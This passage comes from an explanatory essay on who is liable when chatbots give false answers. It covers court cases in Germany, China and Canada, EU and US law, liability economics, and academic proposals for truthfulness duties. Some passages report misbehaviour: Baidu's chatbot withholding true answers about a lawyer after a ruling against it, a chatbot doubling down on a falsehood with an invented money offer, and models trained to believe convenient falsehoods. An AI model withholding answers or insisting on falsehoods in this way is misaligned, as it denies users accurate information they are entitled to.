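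The Munich judges replied in part that Google had offered no evidence for its claim that liability would make AI in search impossible. If Google drops a summary, users can still read the pages it would have summarised. Google's later overviews were also more informative than no overview, because they distinguished the publisher from another company. An order to stop does not require fault, but damages generally do, so an honest error that a provider promptly corrects need not be ruinously expensive.

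This reply works well for claims that no source supports, since users lose nothing when those disappear. It is less convincing for complaints in customer reviews, which could help someone decide whether to buy a subscription. Google could accurately report that reviewers on a named site complain about unfulfilled subscriptions, even if it could not confirm the complaints. The judges did not decide whether this would be enough, but they objected that Google had turned the reviews into its own claims.

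## When people rely on a wrong answer

The Munich publishers sued over what other people would read about them. A false answer can also hurt the person who asked. They may miss a deadline, buy the wrong ticket or put off seeing a doctor. An injunction is little use to someone who has already acted on the answer, so these disputes are mostly about compensation. Courts have to decide whether a company should pay just because its answer was wrong, or only if it was careless.

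### A campus that did not exist

On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that the university does not have. When Liang objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. He then pasted in admissions information from the university's website. The chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the chatbot's provider there for 9,999 yuan.

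The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court published its own account of the case on WeChat on 29 December. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by two lawyers.

The promise did not bind the company, for reasons reported in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, 2026). An AI is not a legal person, so it could not make a promise or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to convey a promise and had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. Ordinary business practice also gave Liang no good reason to rely on the promise.

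Most of these reasons depend on the facts of the case. An insurer that uses a chatbot to quote prices has chosen to make offers through it, and its customers have better grounds for relying on a quote than Liang had for expecting 100,000 yuan. But chatbots also generate absurd offers. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions an AI that offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and set a date for signing the contract.

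### Why the court required fault

Even without the promise, Liang could have won if the false answer itself had made the company liable. But the court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so under the ordinary rule in China's Civil Code Liang had to show fault. The court said strict product liability did not fit because a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, its answers are not usually dangerous in themselves, and the provider has limited ability to foresee or control them. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

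The argument about control is only partly right. No provider could have foreseen this particular answer to Liang, but providers can measure how often their models invent facts and reduce that rate, as the AA-Omniscience results show. Such tests also weaken the argument about quality standards, although none covers everything people ask.

The court then divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

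- It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning at the right moment when a question involves someone's safety or property.
- It must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes the duty to screen out prohibited content as an obligation of result, so a single illegal output puts the provider at fault. Accuracy is an obligation of means, which requires only reasonable effort. Chinese law therefore already judges some AI output by outcome. But the prohibited content includes political speech, so the strictest duty does not necessarily cover the answers that harm users most.

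Liang's provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval, in which the model looks up documents before answering. The court found these measures sufficient, but would have required more from services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

Liang also had no evidence of a loss. He claimed he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts, but the court found that the false answer had not influenced his decisions. He would therefore probably have lost under strict liability too, since that rule removes the need to prove fault but not the need to prove harm. The case is a poor test of which rule is better.

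### An invented prison sentence

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai's analysis for the privacy association IAPP, compares four hallucination cases from 2025 and 2026, two of them Chinese. In the other Chinese case to attract wide attention, the provider lost. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for himself on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Its AI answer stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. The answer linked to a criminal judgment against someone else with the same name.

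Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable at that stage of the technology and that Li's search terms had prompted the answer. Li replied that he had clicked on terms Baidu suggested. A Nanjing court found Baidu at fault because its AI had combined the text with Li's photograph, and an appeal court upheld the ruling. The courts did not hold Baidu liable for the search suggestions, although they had linked Li's name to questions about a prison sentence.

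Both Liang and Li had to show fault, but Li complained of damage to his reputation, which the Civil Code specifically protects, while Liang claimed a purely financial loss. Li's case also involved an accusation of crime, which is an obvious kind of answer to check. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted in a review of the case by China's main legal newspaper, 法治日报 (*舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”*, 2026), argues that Baidu could have taken precautions against such accusations. Other academics cited there suggest that providers should require an authoritative database or several sources before their AI links a person to a crime.

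Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, damages for distress and an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months. The courts ordered only a written apology, because the technology was new and Baidu had since taken steps to fix the problem. Baidu apologised only after Li had the order enforced, and it has applied for a retrial, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). A remedy this light gives providers little reason to invest in better checks.

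The case also illustrates the risk that providers will withhold true answers. In September 2026 a reporter asked Baidu's chatbot who Li was, and it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, but it answered the same question about other lawyers. Li has said he may sue over this too.

### China's national guidance

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. Under the guidance, liability for harm involving AI generally depends on fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance does not create new law but carries considerable practical authority. To decide whether someone was at fault, judges should consider how autonomous the system is, what risks it poses, and whether the parties could foresee and control those risks. Product liability still applies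 to self-driving cars and other physical AI products.

If a model's output harms someone's reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if it receives notice and does not act promptly. The provider's duty is the same whether the model hallucinated or a user deliberately prompted the falsehood, although in the second case the user is liable too. A court official quoted in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (钟, 2026) explains that providers cannot predict and check every output in advance but can act once they receive a complaint.

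This rule would help Li much more than Liang. An AI can repeat a false accusation to other people, so a complaint can prevent further damage. A student who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer has already suffered the loss by the time she learns of the error. The rule on notice also covers only rights such as reputation and privacy, so she would have to rely on the general rule and prove that the provider was careless before it heard of the problem.

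### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt lost money by relying on a wrong answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, he asked it about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after a trip, and it refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

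The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. To win on this ground, a claimant must show that:

- the defendant owed him a duty of care
- it made a false or misleading statement
- it made the statement negligently
- he reasonably relied on it
- he lost something as a result.

The chatbot's answer included a link to the airline's correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Negligence was easy to find because the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a similar lack of evidence hurt the plaintiff.

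In practice this came close to judging the outcome. The tribunal member wrote that Air Canada "is responsible for all the information on its website", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*. An airline whose thoroughly tested chatbot still gave one wrong answer could argue that it had been careful. But it would struggle to persuade a tribunal, because it writes its own refund policy and can easily check the chatbot's answers against it.

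| | Liang | Li | Moffatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Provider | Provider | Deployer |
| False answer | A university campus | A prison sentence | The airline's refund rule |
| Did the defendant take enough care? | Yes | No | No |
| Harm | None proven | Damage to reputation | The lost discount |
| Remedy | None | A written apology | C$650.88, plus interest and fees |

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats Moffatt's case and the German ruling against the clinic Aesthetify as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. That fairly describes cases where companies answer questions about their own business, but not the Hangzhou ruling, which excused an error that a university would have had trouble excusing on its own admissions page.

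Moffatt's case is also weaker evidence about hallucinations than its fame suggests. His conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Air Canada may have used a simpler program that repeated text someone had written. The tribunal did not need to determine which kind of program it was, because the airline owed its customer the same duty either way.

### Medical advice

A wrong answer about health can do much more damage than one about a fare. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often combined with spiritual guidance. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that the advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

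Unlike Liang, he has an injury, but he will probably also have to prove that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT's advice, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism or made it less serious. His record of the conversations may help with the first point, while the second is mainly a question for medical experts.

An American precedent about a book may help OpenAI. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But that publisher had not written the book, whereas OpenAI's own model wrote the advice. The judges also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do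 what it was designed to do.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new ones. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the Directive if a later update substantially modified it.

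An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what its users need and whether it can keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

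This test is stricter than one based on the provider's care, but more lenient than one based only on the outcome. One wrong answer does not automatically make a chatbot defective, since nobody is entitled to expect perfection. But a provider that did everything its competitors do could still be liable if its chatbot was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The provider has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this will rarely help with hallucinations because providers have known about them for years.

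The Directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals:

| Result of relying on a wrong answer | Does the Directive cover this harm? |
|---|---|
| A patient delays treatment and is injured | Yes |
| A user suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A user follows bad repair instructions and floods her home | Yes |
| A user follows bad instructions and destroys her family photos | Yes, if it costs money to recover or replace them |
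| An applicant misses a university deadline | No |
| A traveller pays too much for a ticket | No |
| A bank denies Company X a loan | No |

Even when a wrong answer causes physical injury, it may be unclear whether the answer counts as part of a product. The Directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

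A provider can argue that its chatbot's advice is information too, and that a horseradish remedy should not lead to strict liability just because software wrote it. An injured user can answer that the defect is in the software, which generated a dangerous answer when it should have declined to answer or told her to see a doctor. The user's argument seems stronger, because if information could never reveal a defect in software, the rules would not cover a program that calculated the wrong dose of insulin either, and including software would achieve much less. The preamble does not settle the point, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

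A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She let product liability claims proceed if they arose from defects in the app, but not from the ideas or expression in it. This distinction is easier to apply to a missing age check than to a false sentence, because a model's design is hard to separate from what it writes.

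For financial losses, Europeans mostly depend on national contract and negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier to win. In some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, and claimants could have asked for evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A European in Liang's position would therefore get little help from EU liability law.

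### Deception without intent

US consumer protection law can apply to unintended false statements, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the point matters to their decisions.

A refund rule invented by an American airline's chatbot could meet this test, because the falsehood would concern what the airline was selling. A general chatbot's error about a university fits the test less easily, because the error isn't about the chatbot company's own product. The law is more likely to apply to the company's claims about the chatbot's accuracy.

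In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain its accuracy figures and tell customers about the product's limits. The attorney general did not have to find an injured patient. Rules against misleading accuracy claims make companies more honest about how often their models err, but a company can comply by publishing a high error rate without reducing it.

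The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. None of those is specifically about false answers, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers accuracy. In an earlier inquiry, in 2023, the FTC asked OpenAI directly about false statements concerning real people.

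### What each rule gives a provider reason to do

Economists compare liability rules by the precautions they encourage. Under a negligence rule, a provider avoids paying damages by taking reasonable precautions, and many economists consider a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Under strict liability, the provider pays for all the harm, so it has the same incentive to take those precautions.

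Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that under negligence, a careful company has no reason to consider the harm it still causes, because other people bear it. Strict liability makes the company count that harm when it decides how much of an activity to do, or whether to do it at all. For a chatbot provider, that includes deciding which questions the chatbot should answer and how many people should have access to it.

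An invented example shows the difference. A provider earns €100,000 a month from a chatbot that answers medical questions. Wrong answers injure 20 people a month, at an average cost of €10,000 each. A system that checks answers against medical sources would cost €60,000 and reduce the number of injuries to eight. It would prevent €120,000 of harm for half that amount, so the provider should install it under either rule. The monthly results are then as follows:

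| | Provider under negligence | Provider under strict liability | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the service | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Cost of checking | −€60,000 | −€60,000 | −€60,000 |
| Remaining injuries | 0 | −€80,000 | −€80,000 |
| Total | €40,000 | −€40,000 | −€40,000 |

Under negligence, the provider keeps the service running and makes a profit, although the service does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the provider would lose money, so it would close the service, limit it to safer questions or find a cheaper way to prevent injuries.

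The last column assumes that the provider's income reflects the full value of its answers. The main objection to strict liability is that this assumption is often false. Many people use chatbots for free, and some learn from an answer that they should go to hospital. If such benefits were worth another €90,000 a month, the service would leave society €50,000 better off. The provider would still close it under strict liability, because it would pay for the injuries but earn nothing from these benefits.

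This is a more precise version of the Hangzhou court's worry about innovation. The objection is weaker for a paid service, because a provider that creates €90,000 of extra value may be able to raise its price enough to cover the damages. It is also weaker for information that people can easily find elsewhere, because they would lose little if the service closed.

Negligence also has a drawback, because a court can only require precautions it knows about. Outsiders can see whether a chatbot displays a warning, but they can rarely tell whether its developer should have trained it differently. The Hangzhou court dealt with this by asking whether the provider had reached the average level of the market. If no competitor had installed the checking system in the example, a provider could meet that standard without it, and injuries would stay at 20 a month instead of falling to eight.

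American judges have been wary of treating common industry practice as proof of reasonable care since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A Chinese court could judge accuracy the same way, by asking what the best available models achieve.

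The economic argument also helps explain why a strict approach suited Air Canada better than it would suit Liang's provider. An airline's chatbot answers a limited range of questions and saves the airline staff costs, so the airline receives much of the benefit and can afford an occasional refund. If the airline had to pay for every wrong answer about its fares, it might have the chatbot quote the official policy word for word, and customers would lose very little.

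## Proposals for truthfulness duties that do not depend on intent

Courts have mostly had to fit chatbots into rules that lawmakers wrote for people, publishers and products. Several academics have proposed rules specifically for AI, and most would make a company answerable for false output even if nobody meant to deceive. The academics disagree about what should replace intent.

### Judging the statement

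Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Truthful AI* that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. If a chatbot stated that Company X was sued for fraud, an evaluator would first ask whether the claim was too likely to be false, given how confidently the chatbot stated it. The evaluator would then ask whether a current AI system with the same information could have noticed the problem. It would not matter why the chatbot made the claim or whether anyone lost money over it.

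The second step protects providers from being judged in hindsight. If all the available evidence had pointed to a lawsuit, the sentence would not count as negligent even if it turned out to be wrong. The standard would also rise over time, because better systems can detect more falsehoods.

Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead, meaning that a system never states anything it does not believe. They decided against relying on honesty alone, partly because it was unclear whether the systems of the time had beliefs, and partly because a falsehood can do the same harm whether or not the system believes it. A developer could also evade the rule by building a system whose beliefs nobody could identify. Training might reward a system for believing convenient falsehoods, which it could then repeat honestly. The MASK benchmark has since made honesty easier to measure, but an honest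 model can still make false statements.

They define an AI "lie" without reference to intent, as a falsehood that a system has selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. A ban on negligent falsehoods would cover most such lies without anyone having to prove how the system selected them.

Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would examine statements that people challenged afterwards. Other organisations could try to provoke falsehoods from systems already in use, much as consumer groups test products. A developer that broke the standard might pay a penalty or lose its certificate, with much heavier sanctions for claims that were obviously far from the truth.

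The greatest danger is that a government or company takes control of the body that decides what is true. Evans and colleagues suggest using several evaluators, or a decentralised system like Wikipedia, and basing decisions on evidence instead of precedent. They would also let an AI express almost any view with suitable caveats. For example, it could say that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

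These safeguards would work less well early in a crisis. Evans and colleagues mention a health agency in mid-2020 that wants its AI to tell people COVID-19 is airborne. Adjudicators who followed the official advice of the time might have penalised a confident statement that was true. Adjudication also requires records of what chatbots tell people, and those conversations can be very private. Certification avoids the privacy problem because testers can write their own questions, so it seems the better place to start.

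### Judging the company's care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin propose keeping existing areas of law but changing what they require when a company uses AI. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with a program, so they would use objective standards such as negligence. Where a human is liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to take reasonable care. Where people already owe more than reasonable care, as someone entrusted with a client's interests does, the same duty would apply when a program does the work.

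One proposal for defamation cases is to compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model does not research a story before publishing it. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep updating their safeguards. They would also have to warn users when an answer was especially likely to be false or harmful, but a warning would not excuse a careless design.

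Users who published a chatbot's answer would also have to take reasonable steps to check it. Setting out to generate damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, would count as actual malice.

Ayres and Balkin also want the law to presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption fits badly with the rest of their proposal. Every provider can foresee that its model will invent some accusations, so the presumption could make each of them an intentional wrong, however careful the provider had been. Their discussion of defamation, which relies on reasonable care, is more convincing.

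Under this proposal, a public figure such as Robby Starbuck could win damages from Google by proving that it designed its AI carelessly. The actual malice rule is a serious obstacle to this in the United States, because it comes from the Constitution and lawmakers cannot replace it with a statute.

### Liability after notice

Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?*, tentatively argued in 2023 that a public figure could sometimes meet the current actual malice standard, because an AI company that had been told about a particular falsehood and refused to act might have the required state of mind. Companies would therefore need a way to block specific false claims after receiving notice. This interpretation of existing law needs no new statute. It is also fair to providers, since it blames them for a decision they made knowing the facts.

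People who see the falsehood before the provider receives a notice would get no protection, and neither would a firm that never finds out what a chatbot is telling its customers. A notice can also be wrong. If a fraudster complained about a true answer, the provider would have a good defence in court, but it might still block the answer because that is cheaper than investigating.

In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers the argument that an AI answer can be a valuable first attempt at research, which may be the best argument for giving AI companies immunity from libel claims. This makes sense for users who then check the answer. But Wolf River Electric's case suggests that some customers believe a false answer without checking it and cancel their orders.

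*AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, from the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, makes a narrower proposal. A provider would be liable only for a concrete factual allegation that nobody could reasonably trace to a source and that the user had neither requested nor supplied. The provider would also need to have received notice of the exact prompt and output.

Under the condition about sources, Company X would have to pursue the rival who planted the false page, which is fair if the chatbot accurately attributes the claim and Company X can find the rival. The condition about the prompt is too strict, because a customer who saw the story may not remember what he typed, and the same false claim can appear in answers to many other questions. A notice that identified the claim would normally be enough for the provider to start looking for it.

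### Small errors and large audiences

Many errors are too minor for anyone to complain about. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call much of this output "careless speech", meaning authoritative-sounding answers to factual questions that contain subtle mistakes, leave out vital context, rely on one-sided sources or hide uncertainty. They fear that such answers will gradually degrade shared knowledge, partly because developers will train later models on them. Any one person would find it hard to sue over this harm, as with much environmental damage.

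Wachter and colleagues found that EU law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly on particular sectors and professions. They want a new legal duty for providers to reduce careless speech by aligning models with the truth, using more diverse sources and involving the public in decisions about contentious topics. According to the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), the duty would include openness about training data and building fact-checking and confidence scores into answers. The gap they identified has since narrowed, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, which they had expected not to bind companies such as OpenAI.

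The proposed duty is vague. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech, so a provider might not know whether it had complied. A regulator that could punish one-sided answers would also have considerable power over opinion. Confidence scores and public reporting largely avoid these problems, because a regulator can check whether a provider has introduced them without deciding who is right.

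Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that making models more accurate can backfire, because people may trust them more and check them less. They call this the accuracy paradox. If checking an answer always reveals an error, the share of answers that mislead users is

error rate × share of answers that users do not check

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and users check half of its answers, so it misleads them 5% of the time. If a better version is wrong only 6% of the time but users check just a tenth of its answers, it misleads them 5.4% of the time. These invented numbers show only that a more accurate chatbot can mislead users more often. If the error rate fell to 4%, users would be better off even if they checked nothing.

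Li and colleagues want providers to keep improving accuracy, and they want models to express uncertainty, abstain when necessary and present several views on disputed subjects. They object to lists of AI risks that concentrate on intent or coordination, because hallucinations arise from how models generate text. Similarly, they think the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation would miss a chatbot that steers users through flattery that nobody planned. But their list of hallucinations includes flattery and oversimplification, and a legal duty to avoid everything on it would be very hard to enforce, even if the list is useful to developers.

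Raman and colleagues would set limits on risk instead of judging individual answers. Developers would estimate how often a model generates misinformation and what damage this could do in a particular use. A model that poses little risk when it helps a novelist could do serious harm if lawyers relied on it or a social network spread its answers. Developers would also consider how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how far and fast the falsehood could spread.

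Developers would also check whether a model is calibrated, though Raman and colleagues warn that this can fail when users ask about things unlike the training data. They cite an experiment in which AI-generated misinformation reduced the performance of systems that answer factual questions by 5% to 15% when it was unintentional, and by up to 87% when it was malicious. A developer can therefore measure both kinds of damage in the same way, but cannot assume that they are equally large.

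### Applying the proposals to Company X

None of these proposals discusses the sentence about Company X, so the table applies their general tests to it.

| Proposal | Test | Invented by the chatbot | Planted by a rival | Commissioned by a user | Passed on in good faith | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Could a current AI have recognised the claim as too likely to be false? | Provider | Provider, if it had no good reason to trust the page | User or provider, depending on who mainly caused it | Nobody | A penalty or loss of certification |
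| Ayres and Balkin | Did those responsible take reasonable care? | Provider, if careless | Rival, and provider if careless | User, and provider if its safeguards were poor | Sharer, if careless | Damages |
| Volokh | Did the company know of this falsehood and refuse to act? | Provider, after notice | Rival, and perhaps provider after notice | User | Sharer, if at fault | Damages |
| James Madison Institute | Is the claim untraceable and unprompted, and did the provider have exact notice? | Provider, after notice | Rival | User | Sharer, if at fault | Damages |
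| Wachter and colleagues | Did the provider do enough to reduce careless speech? | Provider | Provider | Probably nobody, since the user did not ask a factual question | Nobody | Changes to the model and public reporting |
| Li and colleagues | Are the model's answers well supported and suitably uncertain? | Provider | Provider | Provider, in part | Nobody | Changes to the model and more transparency |
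| Raman and colleagues | Is the estimated risk too high? | Provider | Provider | Provider, under its limits on deliberate manipulation | Nobody, but sharing raises the estimated risk | More safeguards |

All the proposals could make the provider responsible for the invented sentence, but only three would help Company X recover money for its lost loan. Two of those three require notice first. As a private firm, Company X could still sue for negligence under existing American law, because Volokh's argument about notice concerns cases that require actual malice.

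The proposals differ most when an AI system repeats a false claim from a page planted as propaganda. Evans and colleagues would excuse the provider if it had good reason to trust the source, while the James Madison Institute would usually excuse it because a source existed. The first approach is better because it gives providers a reason to screen out known propaganda sites.

### Changing the audience and the claim

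Ten million people might see the sentence instead of ten. Or the chatbot might forecast, "Company X will be sued for fraud next year", which no one can yet check against court records.

| Proposal | Ten million readers instead of ten | A forecast instead of a court record |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | No change, because the test ignores a statement's effects | A confident forecast may fail the test, but a cautious one passes |
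| Ayres and Balkin | The provider must take more precautions and may owe more in damages | Usually no claim |
| Volokh | Same test, but earlier notice is likely and damages may be higher | Usually no claim |
| James Madison Institute | Same test, but earlier notice is likely and damages may be higher | No claim |
| Wachter and colleagues | Same duty, but stronger reasons for it | Still covered if it hides uncertainty |
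| Li and colleagues | Same approach, but stronger reasons for it | Still covered if it hides uncertainty |
| Raman and colleagues | The risk may become intolerable | Developers can check many forecasts together |

Raman and colleagues give the most weight to audience size, so a false answer that only ten people saw would barely affect their estimate of risk. A regulator could reasonably set priorities this way, but it is a poor way to decide whether Company X deserves compensation.

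If a chatbot predicts that Company X will be sued for fraud, a defamation claim would usually fail because defamation requires a false statement of fact. The prediction could still be a negligent falsehood. Suppose that one in a hundred similar firms is sued for fraud each year, and the chatbot has no other information about Company X. A flat prediction of a lawsuit would be negligent even if somebody did sue, because the evidence didn't justify that confidence. A developer could also test such forecasts as a group. If a model gives 10,000 firms a 1% chance of being sued, about 100 of them should be. Such a test would reveal overconfidence without anyone having to settle the dispute about Company X.

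The proposals that could compensate Company X therefore depend on a fact a court can check. Proposals that cover uncertain forecasts would improve the model but would not compensate the firm.

### The case for keeping intent

The best argument for requiring intent is that it protects honest speakers. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker had some understanding of how others would take his words. As Ayres and Balkin recount, Justice Elena Kagan explained that people may otherwise censor themselves because they are unsure where the legal line is, fear that a court will make a mistake or worry about the cost of a lawsuit. The same concern applies to someone who wants to report a suspected fraud at Company X but cannot be certain of every detail.

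Intent also affects blame, since the rival who invented the lawsuit is more culpable than the colleague who believed it. Finally, requiring intent limits how often officials can judge what is true. They must still decide whether a statement is false before they can show that someone knew it was, but they cannot pursue people who were sincerely mistaken.

A false statement that loses Company X a loan does the same harm whatever the speaker intended. Intent is also hard to prove, and a rule that depends on it can reward people for not checking whether their claims are true. AI makes intent harder to prove, because a liar can claim that the program made a mistake. Evans and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether somebody instructed a system to lie or the falsehood was an accident. A rule that applies only to liars could therefore let some of them escape.

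*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) keeps intent as a legal test and proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. The proposal draws on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies, and it would not require giving AI systems legal personhood. It seems most useful for cases like a sales agent that keeps repeating the fraud story because doing so wins customers from Company X. It would do little about a single hallucination, which shows no persistent goal.

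### Does the case for intent extend to products?

Ayres and Balkin think the concern about chilling speech does not apply to today's AI programs, because the programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid to speak. That is true of the programs but not of the companies that provide them, which can be unsure of the law, fear a mistaken judgment and want to avoid legal costs, and can respond by withholding useful answers.

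Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that the US Constitution probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, though defamation law still applies. Ayres and Balkin reply that even if the protection exists for the sake of listeners, it would not justify a standard based on the speaker's state of mind. Their reasoning is weak here, because they also say that the standard is generally the same whether a court considers the rights of speakers or listeners. If so, the actual malice rule might apply to chatbots too, with courts looking at what the company's employees knew.

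A better reason to treat products differently is that a person afraid of being sued may have no safe option except silence, while a provider can measure its errors, improve the model and spread the cost over millions of users. The provider can also have the chatbot say that it found no record of a lawsuit, which is more useful than no answer. The risk of withheld answers is a good argument against making providers pay for every false sentence, but it does not justify excusing every unintended falsehood.

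The argument about blame applies mainly to punishment. A company that has to correct an answer or compensate a firm it harmed through carelessness is not being accused of lying. The law should still treat a provider more severely if it deliberately trains its model to spread falsehoods about a competitor.

The concern about official power is at least as strong for chatbots as for people, so lawmakers who drop the requirement of intent need some other limit on that power. For the claim that Company X was sued, they could require a court to find the claim false on the available records. For the forecast that Company X is likely to be sued, a regulator could check whether the model's answer conveyed a suitable degree of doubt, without ruling on how likely a lawsuit is.
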